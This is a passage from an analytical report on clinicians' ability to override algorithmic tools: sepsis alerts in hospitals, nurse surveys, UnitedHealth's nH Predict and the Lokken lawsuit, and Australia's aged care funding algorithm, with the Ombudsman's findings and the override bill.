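In all three of these pathways, a clinician can decide that an alert is wrong and take no further action. Some US nurses describe having much less freedom. MeriTalk reported that Senator Ed Markey, introducing a bill on overrides, told a Senate hearing about nurses who need permission from a supervisor, who might be three floors away, to depart from the software's recommendation. He named no nurse or hospital in the remarks MeriTalk quotes, so no particular hospital has had an accusation to respond to.

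A cancer nurse in California told the Wall Street Journal in 2023 about an alert that flagged her patient for sepsis. She was sure the alert was wrong, because the patient had leukaemia, which can produce similar blood counts. She could depart from the hospital's protocol with a doctor's approval, but she believed she would be disciplined if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood as the protocol required, and he didn't have sepsis.

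In 2025, a Nevada nurse told the Associated Press about a newly arrived patient whom software had flagged for sepsis. The protocol called for a large dose of intravenous fluid, but the nurse realised that the patient was on dialysis, and failing kidneys can't clear that much fluid. He told the supervising nurse, who instructed him to follow the protocol. A doctor who happened to be nearby stepped in, and the patient received the fluid slowly.

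These accounts come from the nurses, and the California nurse was also a union representative. Hospitals can reply that an alert only prompts clinical judgement. Duke took this position with Sepsis Watch, instructing clinicians to weigh the output against everything else they knew before confirming or dismissing sepsis. A hospital can also defend a strict protocol by arguing that confident staff miss sepsis too. Before Duke introduced the alerts, nearly half of its emergency patients with sepsis didn't get three basic items of care on time.

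That is a good argument for requiring a blood test, which does little harm if the alert is wrong, but not for making a nurse give a treatment that could injure the patient while someone looks for a supervisor. A better rule would let any nurse pause a risky treatment at once and require a doctor to decide within minutes. In Nevada, the first person the nurse asked didn't resolve the problem, and the second, who did, was there by chance.

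### The survey in Timișoara

Nurses who are free to override AI recommendations may still do so for poor reasons, such as exhaustion. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* (Clej, Fizedean and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 nurses in early 2025 at a 1,140-bed hospital in Timișoara, Romania. The hospital was gradually introducing AI that rated patients' risk of deteriorating, reordered task lists and suggested text for notes. The nurses rated how likely they would be to override, dismiss or change the AI's recommendation in eight scenarios, including one in which a risk score flags a stable patient as high-risk.

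Clej and colleagues sorted the nurses into three groups: over-trusting (26.8%), balanced (41.0%) and resistant (32.2%). These names are a little misleading, because the researchers formed the groups from six measures of work and wellbeing, including fatigue, sleep and resilience. They added the trust labels afterwards because the groups also differed in their attitudes to AI. The "over-trusting" nurses had the lightest burden and the least trouble sleeping. The researchers did not check how accurate the AI was, so the survey can't establish that these nurses trusted it too much.

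After the researchers adjusted for the other factors, alert fatigue had the strongest association with nurses' intention to override, though the association was modest. A fatigue score five points higher (on a scale from 12 to 60) was associated with an override score 1.6 points higher (on a scale from 8 to 40). Before adjustment, balanced trust had the strongest association, and nurses who scored higher on it were less inclined to override.

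Nurses also intended to override more when they felt less psychological safety, the belief that one can raise concerns and admit mistakes without being punished. Dismissing an alert when nobody notices doesn't take the confidence that disagreeing openly does. A nurse who doesn't dare tell her manager that a tool is unreliable may stop reading its alerts, and the manager never learns about the problem.

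Moral distress, the strain of knowing the right thing to do and feeling unable to do it, accounted for about a third of the association between alert fatigue and nurses' intention to override. This indirect link was more than three times as strong among nurses who reported low psychological safety as among those who reported high psychological safety.

The survey measured what nurses said they would do, at one point in time, and included no logs of real alerts or overrides. Fewer than one nurse in five had received training on the tools. Fatigue may lead nurses to reject alerts, but nurses who already distrust AI may also find its alerts more tiring.

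Clej and colleagues conclude that nurses' responses depend less on the technology than on workload, ethical strain and team climate, but their survey didn't measure the quality of the alerts, so it can't support that comparison. The survey still gives managers a reason to look at staffing and morale, as well as the software, when overrides rise. Nurses on night or rotating shifts scored about 24% higher than day nurses on intention to override, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for factors such as fatigue and distress.

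### When the prediction misleads

An override protects a patient only if someone notices that the AI is wrong. In a 2025 experiment published in npj Digital Medicine, Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University tested how well nurses do this. They had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assess ten past cases for signs of an approaching emergency, with and without AI. The most accurate AI predictions improved participants' performance by roughly 50% to 60%, while the most misleading ones worsened it by about 100%. Explaining the predictions to participants didn't prevent this decline.

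The participants could have ignored the AI every time. Most were students. Experienced nurses may be better at resisting bad predictions, but only 12 took part, which is too few to tell.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues found similar trouble among qualified clinicians in a 2023 JAMA study. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients who were struggling to breathe. Unaided, the clinicians made the right diagnosis 73% of the time. When they saw predictions from a deliberately biased AI, their accuracy fell by about 11 percentage points, and explaining the predictions again made no significant difference.

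Both experiments used cases on a screen, so participants couldn't see a patient in person. This makes them a limited guide to bedside care but a close match for the work of a remote nurse, who reads much the same record that the model used. If that record is out of date, the nurse and the model are likely to make the same mistake. A nurse at the bedside can notice grey skin or new confusion, which the software may have no data on. This is a good reason to prefer pathways that send someone to the patient, and to have staff write down their own impression before they look at the score.

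An organisation that relies on staff overrides to keep patients safe should test whether staff can spot the software's errors. It could mix past cases in which the software was wrong with cases in which it was right, and count how many of the errors staff catch. If they catch half, the hazard log shouldn't list "staff will override" as a dependable safeguard.

### What a nursing home could borrow

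Using a nurse to screen alerts is the idea that would transfer most easily to care homes. A single home couldn't spare one, but a company with 30 homes could employ a remote nurse for all of them, and Australia's virtual nursing pilot already has remote nurses working with homes. Like Duke, the company could also set the alert threshold by how many alerts that nurse can investigate properly, and drop calls about problems that staff are already treating.

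Duke's nurses learned some phone habits that would work elsewhere. They gave their name and role, asked whether it was a good time, and mentioned something from the patient's record to show that they had read it. Some avoided calling just before a shift change, which is sensible only for routine concerns.

Hospital warning software would transfer badly to nursing homes because it relies on frequent blood tests and measurements of pulse, blood pressure and breathing. A home might take those measurements once a day or less, and blood tests are rarer still, so a model that updated every 20 minutes would mostly be recalculating from the same numbers. A vendor that quotes results from hospitals should have to show that its model works on the data that nursing homes collect.

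Care homes also have no rapid response team, and few can take blood, get the result and start intravenous antibiotics within three hours. Kaiser's lower death rate depended on staff who could act quickly once a nurse raised the alarm. The nearest equivalents in a home are an out-of-hours doctor and an ambulance, so a time limit on waiting for the doctor is even more important there.

Care homes also have to divide authority differently. At Duke, remote nurses deferred to doctors who could see the patient. In a home, the person who can see the resident is often a care worker, so the remote nurse should be able to raise a concern but never to veto one raised at the bedside.

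False alerts also do more harm in a care home than in a hospital. A wrong sepsis warning in a hospital usually leads to a phone call and perhaps a blood test, but in a care home it could send a frail resident with dementia to an emergency department at night, possibly against her recorded wishes. Someone should look at the resident before staff call an ambulance based on a score.

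## Predicted length of stay in US nursing homes: nH Predict

The staff who use nH Predict's estimate to manage coverage work for the patient's insurer, whereas the nurses who screened sepsis alerts worked for the hospital treating the patient. The nursing home's nurses and therapists can't change the estimate.

nH Predict estimates how long someone will need care in a skilled nursing facility, a US nursing home that provides daily nursing or rehabilitation, often after a hospital stay. The insurers in this case run Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Insurers and nursing homes both have financial interests that could bias their judgement of how long a patient needs care. Medicare pays the insurers a largely fixed amount per member, so they save money on shorter stays, while nursing homes usually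 charge by the day and earn more from longer ones.

### What the software estimates

A UnitedHealth Group subsidiary bought naviHealth, the company behind nH Predict, in 2020. According to Wendell Potter, a former insurance executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices, the tool compares a new patient with a database of about six million others (*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, 2026). In a court filing, UnitedHealth Group says the tool estimates the length of stay, how much the patient is likely to improve, the risk of a return to hospital, and the help they will need afterwards (*Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses*, 2026).

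A predicted length of stay can help families plan. If a patient lives up a flight of stairs and will probably go home in two weeks, the family needs those two weeks to arrange help.

An estimate based on similar patients can go out of date. For example, an invented patient, Mr Alvarez, is 84 and has broken his hip. The software predicts a stay of 17 days. On day 12 he catches a chest infection and misses most of a week's therapy, so he now needs about 23 days. The prediction may have been reasonable when he arrived.

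UnitedHealth says that its staff also use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs the care. The estimate can therefore affect coverage even if nobody relies on it when making the decision. Mr Alvarez is likely to face a review around day 17, while a patient with a predicted stay of 30 days may not face one until much later.

### Who can disagree with the estimate

NaviHealth's care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, works with the patient and the facility and is the first person who can depart from the estimate. Coordinators may approve more days but not refuse them. If a coordinator can't establish that the care is still necessary, the case goes to a medical director, a doctor who also works for naviHealth. UnitedHealth Group says that only these doctors can end coverage, and that they do so without relying on nH Predict.

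This division of power is sensible in principle, like a care home rule that lets any worker add a precaution but requires someone senior to remove one. naviHealth has about 1,500 coordinators reviewing stays, another 460 staff handling requests for admission, and 122 medical directors, or one doctor for every 16 other reviewers. The system therefore depends heavily on which cases the coordinators refer to the doctors.

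The medical director applies Medicare's test to the patient's records. Broadly, the patient must need skilled nursing or rehabilitation every day, and a nursing facility must be the only practical place to get it. Mr Alvarez's physiotherapist has no say in the decision, but she writes some of those records. She will help him more by noting that he still can't climb a step without two people holding him than by arguing that 17 days is too short.

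Facility staff may never see nH Predict's estimate. UnitedHealth says the tool provides information to facilities, patients and families, but patients suing the company allege that its staff refused requests for the reports and called them proprietary. Even a facility that receives a report can't correct a wrong entry and run the software again. Its staff can't change the estimate, much as assessors in Australia's aged care system can't override classifications.

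### Two days' notice

If the medical director decides to end coverage, the facility must give the patient written notice, even if its own clinicians disagree. The patient can then appeal to an independent reviewer under contract to Medicare. The time limits below come from the federal Medicare Advantage regulations and the standard notice. The patient's normal co-payments apply throughout.

| Step | Time limit | Who pays for the care |
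|---|---|---|
| Facility delivers the notice | At least two days before coverage ends | Insurer, until the end date |
| Patient requests a fast appeal | Noon on the day before coverage ends | Insurer, until the end date |
| Insurer sends the reviewer its reasons and the records | End of the day on which it learns of the appeal | Insurer, until the end date |
| Reviewer decides | End of the day after it has the information it needs | Insurer, if the patient wins. Otherwise the patient pays for any days after the end date |
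| Patient asks the reviewer to reconsider | Within 60 days. The reviewer then has 14 days | Patient, who can recover the cost by winning |

Suppose Mr Alvarez gets his notice on a Monday and his coverage ends on Wednesday. He has until noon on Tuesday to appeal, and he should have an answer by Wednesday evening. If the insurer sends its papers late and delays the answer, it has to pay for the extra days. Otherwise, if he loses the appeal and stays in the nursing home, he starts paying on Thursday.

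When everyone keeps to the timetable, the first appeal costs the patient little or nothing, but calling in time is difficult. If a man recovering from a chest infection gets a notice on Friday that his coverage ends on Sunday, he has until noon on Saturday to call. Since 2025, he can still appeal to the same reviewer if he misses the deadline, but he loses the protection of the fast timetable.

A second appeal is much riskier, because 14 days of waiting would cost Mr Alvarez $4,200 at an illustrative price of $300 a day. Many patients would go home instead, whether or not they were ready. Even if he wins, the insurer can review the case again and issue another notice, which he would have to appeal separately.

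A patient whom the insurer refuses to cover from the start follows a different process. Since January 2026, insurers have had seven days to answer an ordinary request for advance approval, or 72 hours if it is urgent. An appeal goes first to the insurer, which has 72 hours to decide an urgent case, and then automatically to an outside reviewer if the insurer upholds its refusal. In the meantime, nobody has agreed to pay for the nursing home, so the patient waits in hospital, goes home or pays for the nursing home themselves.

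### The 1% target

Coordinators can approve more days, but this power is of little use if they risk their jobs by using it. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported on internal naviHealth documents about the algorithm's use. Potter writes that the documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline.

1% of a 17-day stay is about four hours, so the target makes sense only as an average. Suppose a coordinator has 40 patients whose predicted stays average 17 days, or 680 days in total. The target allows her 6.8 days above that total. If she approves six extra days for Mr Alvarez, she has 0.8 days left, and the next patient who recovers slowly will put her over the target unless someone else leaves earlier than predicted.

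The patients' lawyers, Riebel, Asp and colleagues (2026), allege in *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* that the company doesn't let staff depart from the predictions and disciplines or dismisses those who do. They also allege that it evaluates coordinators directly on how closely they follow the software.

UnitedHealth mainly argues that coordinators' targets are irrelevant because coordinators can't deny coverage. It has also agreed to produce documents showing that medical directors' pay didn't depend on how many requests they approved or refused. Those documents would be useful evidence about the medical directors, but they wouldn't address the pressure on coordinators, who decide which cases the medical directors consider.

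Suppose 40 patients still need care on the day their predicted stay ends. A coordinator who is free to use her judgement approves 30 of them and refers the 10 unclear cases to a doctor, while one who is worried about her figures refers all 40. If the doctor has no target to meet and wrongly ends coverage in one of every ten cases referred by either coordinator, the first coordinator's patients suffer one wrong decision and the second's suffer four.

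The doctors' decisions may also not have been fully independent of the software. From 2019 until May 2023, naviHealth's reviewers ran an nH Predict report whenever they referred a request for admission to a medical director. UnitedHealth Group says the doctors never relied on the tool to refuse these requests. That may be true, but clinicians in the hospital experiments found it hard to ignore a misleading prediction once they had seen it.

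Riebel and colleagues also cite a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. naviHealth began working for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019, so nH Predict could have contributed to the rise. But the Senate's figures are for requests for approval before admission, including requests for types of rehabilitation for which UnitedHealth says it doesn't use nH Predict. The company also points out that the investigation covered several other automated tools. The rise is good evidence that UnitedHealth became stricter, but much weaker evidence that nH Predict was the reason.

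The best evidence would be the staff records. UnitedHealth told the court that collecting them for its 2,300 current clinicians would take at least 2,300 hours, and that the records might not explain why someone lost their job. The files generally don't include managers' notes or informal reprimands, so they may not show that a manager told a coordinator to bring her numbers down if this was said only in conversation.

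### Where the "90% error rate" comes from

The lawsuit's best-known claim is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate. Potter explains that the plaintiffs base this figure on the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that they say only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody has checked the other 99,800, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18%, if all of those were right, to 99.98%, if all of them were wrong.

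Appealed cases aren't a random sample, so the 90% reversal rate can't be applied to denials that weren't appealed. People are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, a determined relative or a facility that helps with the paperwork, which would make the rate higher than it would be across all denials. But a patient with dementia and no family may have an excellent case and never appeal. The first effect is probably larger, but appeals data alone can't confirm that.

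A reversal also doesn't prove that the software made an error. Mr Alvarez could win his appeal because of an infection nobody could have predicted, or because the facility sent a therapy record that was missing the first time. And the 90% figure leaves out every stay the insurer approved in full, including those the software predicted accurately.

The 0.2% may be too low. According to Potter, Medicare Advantage insurers refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, and patients appealed about 12% of those refusals and won more than 80% of the appeals. Insurers or outside reviewers therefore reversed at least 300,000 refusals, nearly one in ten of the total. That share is lower than the 90% figure but much more reliable, and it is still bad. For nursing home requests that naviHealth handled, federal investigators found that plans reversed 97% of the denials that patients appealed.

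A better way to estimate the error rate is to draw denials at random and have independent doctors check them. The inspector general of the US health department did this for a 2022 report, using 250 denied requests for advance approval from one week in June 2019. Reviewers found that 13% met Medicare's rules. The sample covered all kinds of care and came from just before naviHealth started work for UnitedHealth's plans, so it isn't an estimate for nH Predict. But the gap between 13% and the figure of more than 80% from appeals suggests how misleading appeals can be as a measure of the error rate.

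Such a check may be possible in this case. UnitedHealth Group says it offered the plaintiffs records for a random sample of the people they want to represent, and got no reply.

### What Medicare's rules allow

Medicare lets Medicare Advantage insurers use algorithms to help with coverage decisions, within limits. Under a rule that took effect for 2024, they must base decisions about medical necessity on each patient's circumstances, including their medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. A doctor or other suitably qualified professional must review any refusal on medical grounds.

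In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency that runs Medicare, sent insurers guidance that applies to tools like nH Predict. Insurers may use software to predict how long a patient will stay, but they may not end care based on that prediction alone. Before issuing a notice ending coverage, they have to reassess the patient and find that he no longer meets the requirements for that level of care. In Mr Alvarez's case, the insurer would have to consider how he is walking on day 17, after the infection.

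This is a good rule, but an insurer can satisfy it on paper while giving coordinators little freedom. The guidance covers the grounds for ending care but not staff targets. A coordinator worried about her average can arrange a proper reassessment on exactly the predicted day and refer every doubtful case, and the file would contain everything the guidance requires. A regulator could find the problem only by comparing predicted and actual stays across thousands of patients and reading the coordinators' performance reviews.

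The agency proposed further rules on AI in Medicare Advantage in November 2024, but left them out of the final version the following April.

### The lawsuit so far

The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a Minnesota federal court in November 2023. The case is named after Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Other patients have since joined, including Frank Perry. The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth ended coverage of his four stays after about 19, 10, 12 and 14 days.

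In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty to carry out a contract in good faith. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that clinical staff and doctors would make decisions about insurance claims, and the remaining question is whether the company kept that promise. The court won't decide whether Mr Lokken needed a twentieth day or whether the insurer followed the 2024 guidance.

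In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), the plaintiffs seek money mainly on the theory that members paid too much for their insurance, because they were promised decisions by clinicians but got decisions by software. On this theory, they could win without proving that any particular denial was wrong. Alternatively, they ask for compensation for the breaches themselves.

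On 9 March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, granting the plaintiffs' requests wholly or partly in six of seven categories, according to Becker's, in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The order covers performance reviews and pay data for coordinators as well as medical directors, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. The coordinators' records, which UnitedHealth had argued were irrelevant, are the documents most likely to show whether staff could depart from the prediction in practice.

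The court hasn't yet ruled on whether UnitedHealth broke its promise or whether the plaintiffs may represent everyone in the same position. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class status and set a trial-ready date of 6 December 2027.

Those dates may already be outdated. On 1 September the magistrate judge let UnitedHealth add a defence, the "filed rate" doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that a regulator has approved. The same court's *Scheduling Order* (2026) postponed the deadline for the plaintiffs' expert evidence by a month, to 14 October, and required both sides to propose new dates for the later stages. A trial before 2028 now looks unlikely.

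## Australia's aged care assessment algorithm, which assessors cannot override

Assessors use Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool to record how much help an older person needs at home. Two algorithms then set the person's government funding and priority in the queue, and assessors can't change either result, even when they think it is clinically wrong. The case is unusually well documented for a system that staff can't override, because the government has released officials' emails about limiting the override and a federal watchdog has investigated the system. The tool plays no part in treatment inside care facilities, but it can affect nursing homes, since someone who gets too little help at home may need residential care sooner.

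*Aged care single assessment system*, a report by the national audit office (ANAO), describes the algorithm that sets funding as "rules-based". But part of it comes from data. An official's email, among the documents in Blackwood (2026), *Dot points on override*, mentions a layer of regression equations, which statisticians fit to past cases. Whether or not that counts as AI, assessors must accept the classification the software gives them.

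### From the interview to a funding level

Mrs Novak, an invented applicant, is 83, lives alone and has Parkinson's disease. An assessor visits or phones her and asks about her health, mobility and circumstances. Some answers lead to further questions, or to one of 11 validated tests of things like memory and walking. If Mrs Novak isn't managing her incontinence, an assessor without clinical qualifications needs a clinical supervisor's help to continue.

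Under the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Assessor Portal User Guide 6*, assessors can start from the answers in an earlier assessment. This saves time but could carry over outdated answers, so assessors must tick a box on every page to confirm the information is correct.

Once the assessor finalises the answers, the funding algorithm works through three layers. The first covers what Mrs Novak can do for herself, and the second covers how well her existing help meets her needs. The third covers "compounding factors", which make her situation more complicated than that of others with similar abilities and support.

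The result is one of eight levels of the Support at Home programme, a place in a separate programme for people who need less help, or a finding that she is ineligible for ongoing help. Level 1 is worth A$10,731 a year and level 8 is worth A$78,106, or roughly A$200 to A$1,500 a week, according to the Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. An error of one level changes a person's funding by between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. The second algorithm sets her priority, which affects how long she waits for the money. An assessment delegate, who has the legal power to make the decision, then approves it.

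Assessors see the funding level only after finalising their answers. This makes it harder for them to adjust their answers until the software produces the level they had in mind.

### How the override disappeared

The department did not at first decide how much say people would have in funding decisions. It trialled the tool for three months from April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. Taylor Fry, a consultancy that reviewed the data, noted that a person might still make the final funding decision, and it did not examine whether the system was good enough to decide without one. The consultancy also thought it prudent to run a system like this for a period before using it to determine anyone's funding.

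The trial produced little data from some tests. Fewer than 3% of participants (at most about 660 people) completed each of the tests for incontinence and depression, probably because most didn't meet the criteria for taking them. Assessors rarely used the memory tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them how important these tests were.

Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that early guidance promised assessors an override. According to the released documents, it was removed in the last weeks before 1 November 2025, when Support at Home and a new Aged Care Act took effect. On 14 October Rachel Blackwood, who headed the department's assessment branch, summarised the law for a colleague, saying that delegates had to follow the criteria, methods or procedures in the rules when they decided a classification. Officials were still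 exchanging example cases on 19 and 20 October. One official wrote that some draft instructions ran into "the authority issue", presumably meaning that staff had no legal power to depart from the algorithm.

In a notice scheduled for Friday 31 October, the day before the new system started, the department told assessors not to use the override to move someone between levels, such as from level 3 to level 4. Officials planned to phone every assessment organisation that Friday and meet managers the following week.

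The department called the change a clarification, but its staff evidently expected assessors to disagree, because they prepared an answer to the complaint "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". Their answer was that the algorithm drew on more than 22,000 assessments and that assessors still used their judgement when they filled in the tool.

### What assessors can still change

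The software still has an override button, which lets an assessor replace one ongoing funding level with another and asks for a reason. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing forbids assessors to make this change and delegates to approve it, but this is a legal rule that the software doesn't enforce. According to the 2025 documents, officials planned to monitor how assessors used the button and to raise improper overrides with the assessors' employers.

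Assessors can use the button to recommend end-of-life care, a move into residential care, or a short period of restorative care, which helps people regain independence. They can't use it to change "ineligible" to ongoing help at home. There is no exception for First Nations people, although assessors can choose culturally appropriate tests. The instructions on restorative care contradict each other. One passage lists "ineligible" among the results assessors can override, but another requires the algorithm to have first produced an ongoing Support at Home level.

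People who transferred from the previous home care programme keep their old level if a reassessment gives them a lower one.

Assessors have much more control over the answers. Suppose an assessor visits Mrs Novak in the morning, when her tablets are working, and records that she walks without help. Her daughter then phones to say that by evening Mrs Novak can't get out of her chair. The assessor can correct the answer before finalising the form. After that, the delegate has to return the form before the assessor can change it. If the delegate has already made the decision, they have 42 days from then to request a correction. With the right answer, the algorithm may well produce a higher level.

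But suppose all the answers are accurate and the algorithm still produces level 3, when the assessor thinks Mrs Novak needs level 5. The assessor has no answers to correct and has to accept level 3.

An assessor in that position might be tempted to exaggerate. This would be improper but hard to detect, because nobody else may have watched Mrs Novak walk. It would also do more damage than an open override, which is recorded with a reason, because it would distort the data the department needs to check its algorithm. Nobody knows how often assessors do this, if at all, but they have a motive because they can change the answers but not the result.

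### Requests for review

Mrs Novak can ask the department to reconsider her level. She or her registered supporter, a person formally recorded as helping her, must apply in writing within 28 days of receiving the decision. The assessor has no right to request a reconsideration, even if they disagree with the result.

Liao reports that people made 989 such requests after November 2025, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25. If all 989 had arrived by early June, when the department gave an update on them, the monthly average rose from 14 to about 141. Publicity and unfamiliarity with the new programme probably account for some of the increase. Requests are still rare, however. Assessors completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). If they continued at that pace, fewer than one assessment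 in a hundred led to a request.

By early June the department had finalised 606 of the requests.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Department kept the original decision | 92 |
| Department varied the decision or set it aside | 132 |
| Applicant withdrew | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |
| Not accounted for | 65 |
| Total finalised | 606 |

The published categories add up to only 541, so it isn't clear what happened to the other 65 requests. The department changed the outcome in 59% of the 224 requests with a known decision, but the true share could be from 46% to 68%, depending on what happened to the missing 65. The withdrawals are also hard to interpret, because some applicants may have given up while others may have got what they needed through a new assessment.

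On the department's reading of the law, the rules determine the classification once the answers are entered, so a reviewer could presumably change a level only by finding a mistake in the answers or in how staff had applied the rules. A successful review may therefore not mean that the algorithm was wrong. If Mrs Novak's answers were accurate, a review would leave her at level 3, and the table would list her case as a decision the department had confirmed.

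The figures also cover only people who complained, a weakness they share with the appeals against nH Predict's users. Providers don't have to report an unsuitable funding level under the Serious Incident Response Scheme, so complaints and reviews are the main record of what goes wrong.

### New routes for difficult cases

The government has since added several routes for difficult cases. On 3 June 2026 it announced a priority assessment pathway for people with motor neurone disease, which can leave someone unable to walk or swallow within months. Liao reports that the tool had repeatedly underestimated the urgency of these cases. The pathway does not cover people with other illnesses that progress just as fast.

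In July the government announced a formal route for assessors to send the department decisions they think are wrong, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which summarises a report in The Guardian. This is an improvement for assessors, but the algorithm still makes the final funding decision, and they can change only its inputs. If Mrs Novak's answers are already accurate, it is hard to see what the department could do for her.

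The Older Persons Advocacy Network, which helps older people with complaints about aged care, called the route "a sensible approach". It also wanted a role for independent advocates, clearer appeal rights, and a way to account for needs that change after the assessment.

The government has announced a further review route, this time for exceptional circumstances. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) dates the announcement to 16 October, and EconoTimes reports that the government doesn't expect the route to begin until January 2027. It is unclear how this route will fit with the July one, or whether the reviewer will be able to choose a level that the algorithm didn't produce. If so, someone more senior could override the algorithm, though probably slowly. Otherwise, the route will be another check of the answers. The department seems to read the current law as allowing only such a check.

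### The Ombudsman's findings

Commonwealth Ombudsman Iain Anderson, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began examining complaints about the tool in April 2026. HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026) noted that he wasn't directly investigating the algorithm. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the inquiry and called human oversight essential.

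Anderson's 104-page report, published on 26 October, is strong evidence of how the department ran the system. It is weak evidence of the algorithm's accuracy, because he did not test whether the results were clinically correct or estimate how many people had received a wrong one.

He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* also quotes him as writing that the department "may still not" understand key parts of the legal framework it had created. The October 2025 emails support this second criticism, because they show that officials were still testing example cases less than two weeks before the system started.

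Anderson also criticised the supervision of assessors. The department had not enforced the quality controls in its contracts with assessment organisations or verified that all assessors held the required clinical qualifications. It also made too little use of complaints to find faults. One complaint came from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease and considerable needs, who faced a wait of ten to eleven months.

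The report describes the tool as, without more transparency, a "technological black box". A year earlier, an official had written that the algorithm was not a black box and that independent experts could examine it. The official noted that the department took this approach with AN-ACC, the system that classifies nursing home residents for funding. Both descriptions of the home care algorithm are reasonable, because a statistician can easily check regression equations, but the published rules contained only the algorithm's first two layers and left out the equations in the third. The department published information about the algorithm on 6 October 2026, 11 months after the launch. Anderson welcomed this but wasn't sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

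He found that the department had not complied with two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly calculated welfare debts. One was to give people a way to seek review, plain-language explanations and access to the algorithms, and the other was to have a body monitor and audit automated decisions. Peter Willcocks, a member of the government's own aged care advisory panel, had already compared the tool with Robodebt. The two are similar in their poor explanations and lack of a human check, but Robodebt was unlawful, whereas the department says the law requires staff to accept the algorithm's result.

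The two sides also disagree about testing. The department cited the 22,000 trial assessments in 2023 and the more than 200,000 assessments that informed later changes to the algorithm. Anderson replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. The department apparently did not test the current version, which sets funding and which no one can overrule. It could still learn from the earlier cases by running them through the current algorithm and comparing its levels with the ones people received at the time. Independent experts could then study the largest differences.

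The most important of Anderson's ten recommendations would change the law. EconoTimes reports that it would let assessment delegates substitute their own decision if a result was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. Other reports describe this as a power for assessors. If delegates held the power, two people would have to agree, since the assessor would still make the recommendation.

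The department "noted" this recommendation, without committing to act on it, and pointed to its July escalation route. According to the UA.News summary, Anderson doubted that this route was enough. The responsible ministers, Mark Butler and Sam Rae, promised to consider the report. They had already announced an independent review of the funding and priority systems, due to report in the first half of 2027. In March, Rae had said that the tool was "doing a good job", but the ministers now acknowledged that the assessment system "isn't always getting it right".

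### The Senate committee and the override bill

A Senate committee went further in its interim report in November. Its 19 recommendations included an immediate change in the law to let clinicians override the algorithms at the point of assessment, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. That article wrongly calls Rae the health minister, so its finer details may be unreliable. If the assessor could correct a level before the decision went out, applicants like Mrs Novak wouldn't have to understand the result, find out about the review process and apply within 28 days.

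The opposition's health spokesperson, Senator Anne Ruston, had already introduced a bill to restore the override. It would let qualified assessors vary the algorithm's result when, in their clinical judgement, it was wrong. The bill would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and would allow a new assessment for anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believed the algorithm got their case wrong.

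The bill was still before the Senate when Liao wrote about it in mid-2026. The later petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* claims that the Senate has since passed it and that the government is blocking it. A campaign petition isn't a reliable source on parliamentary business, though a bill passed by the Senate still needs the lower house, where the government has a majority and could block it. The committee was still asking for a law change in November, so the bill had evidently not taken effect by then.

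| Route | Who can start it | Who decides | Could Mrs Novak get level 5 if her answers are accurate? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | The older person or registered supporter | Department | Probably not | Available |
| July escalation | Assessor | Department reviews, but the algorithm sets the level | No | Announced July 2026 |
| Exceptional circumstances review | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Expected January 2027 |
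| Ombudsman's proposal | Assessor, by recommending it | Assessment delegate | Yes | Needs a new law |
| Ruston's bill | Assessor | Qualified assessor | Yes | Not law |

### Consistency or individual judgement

The government's main argument for barring overrides is that fairness requires similar funding for people with similar needs. Overrides could weaken that, because some assessors may be more generous than others, and a confident family may persuade an assessor to grant a higher level of funding that a woman living alone wouldn't think to ask for. Funding is also limited. On 30 June more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help, according to HeadTopics, so extra money for one person could mean a longer wait for another.

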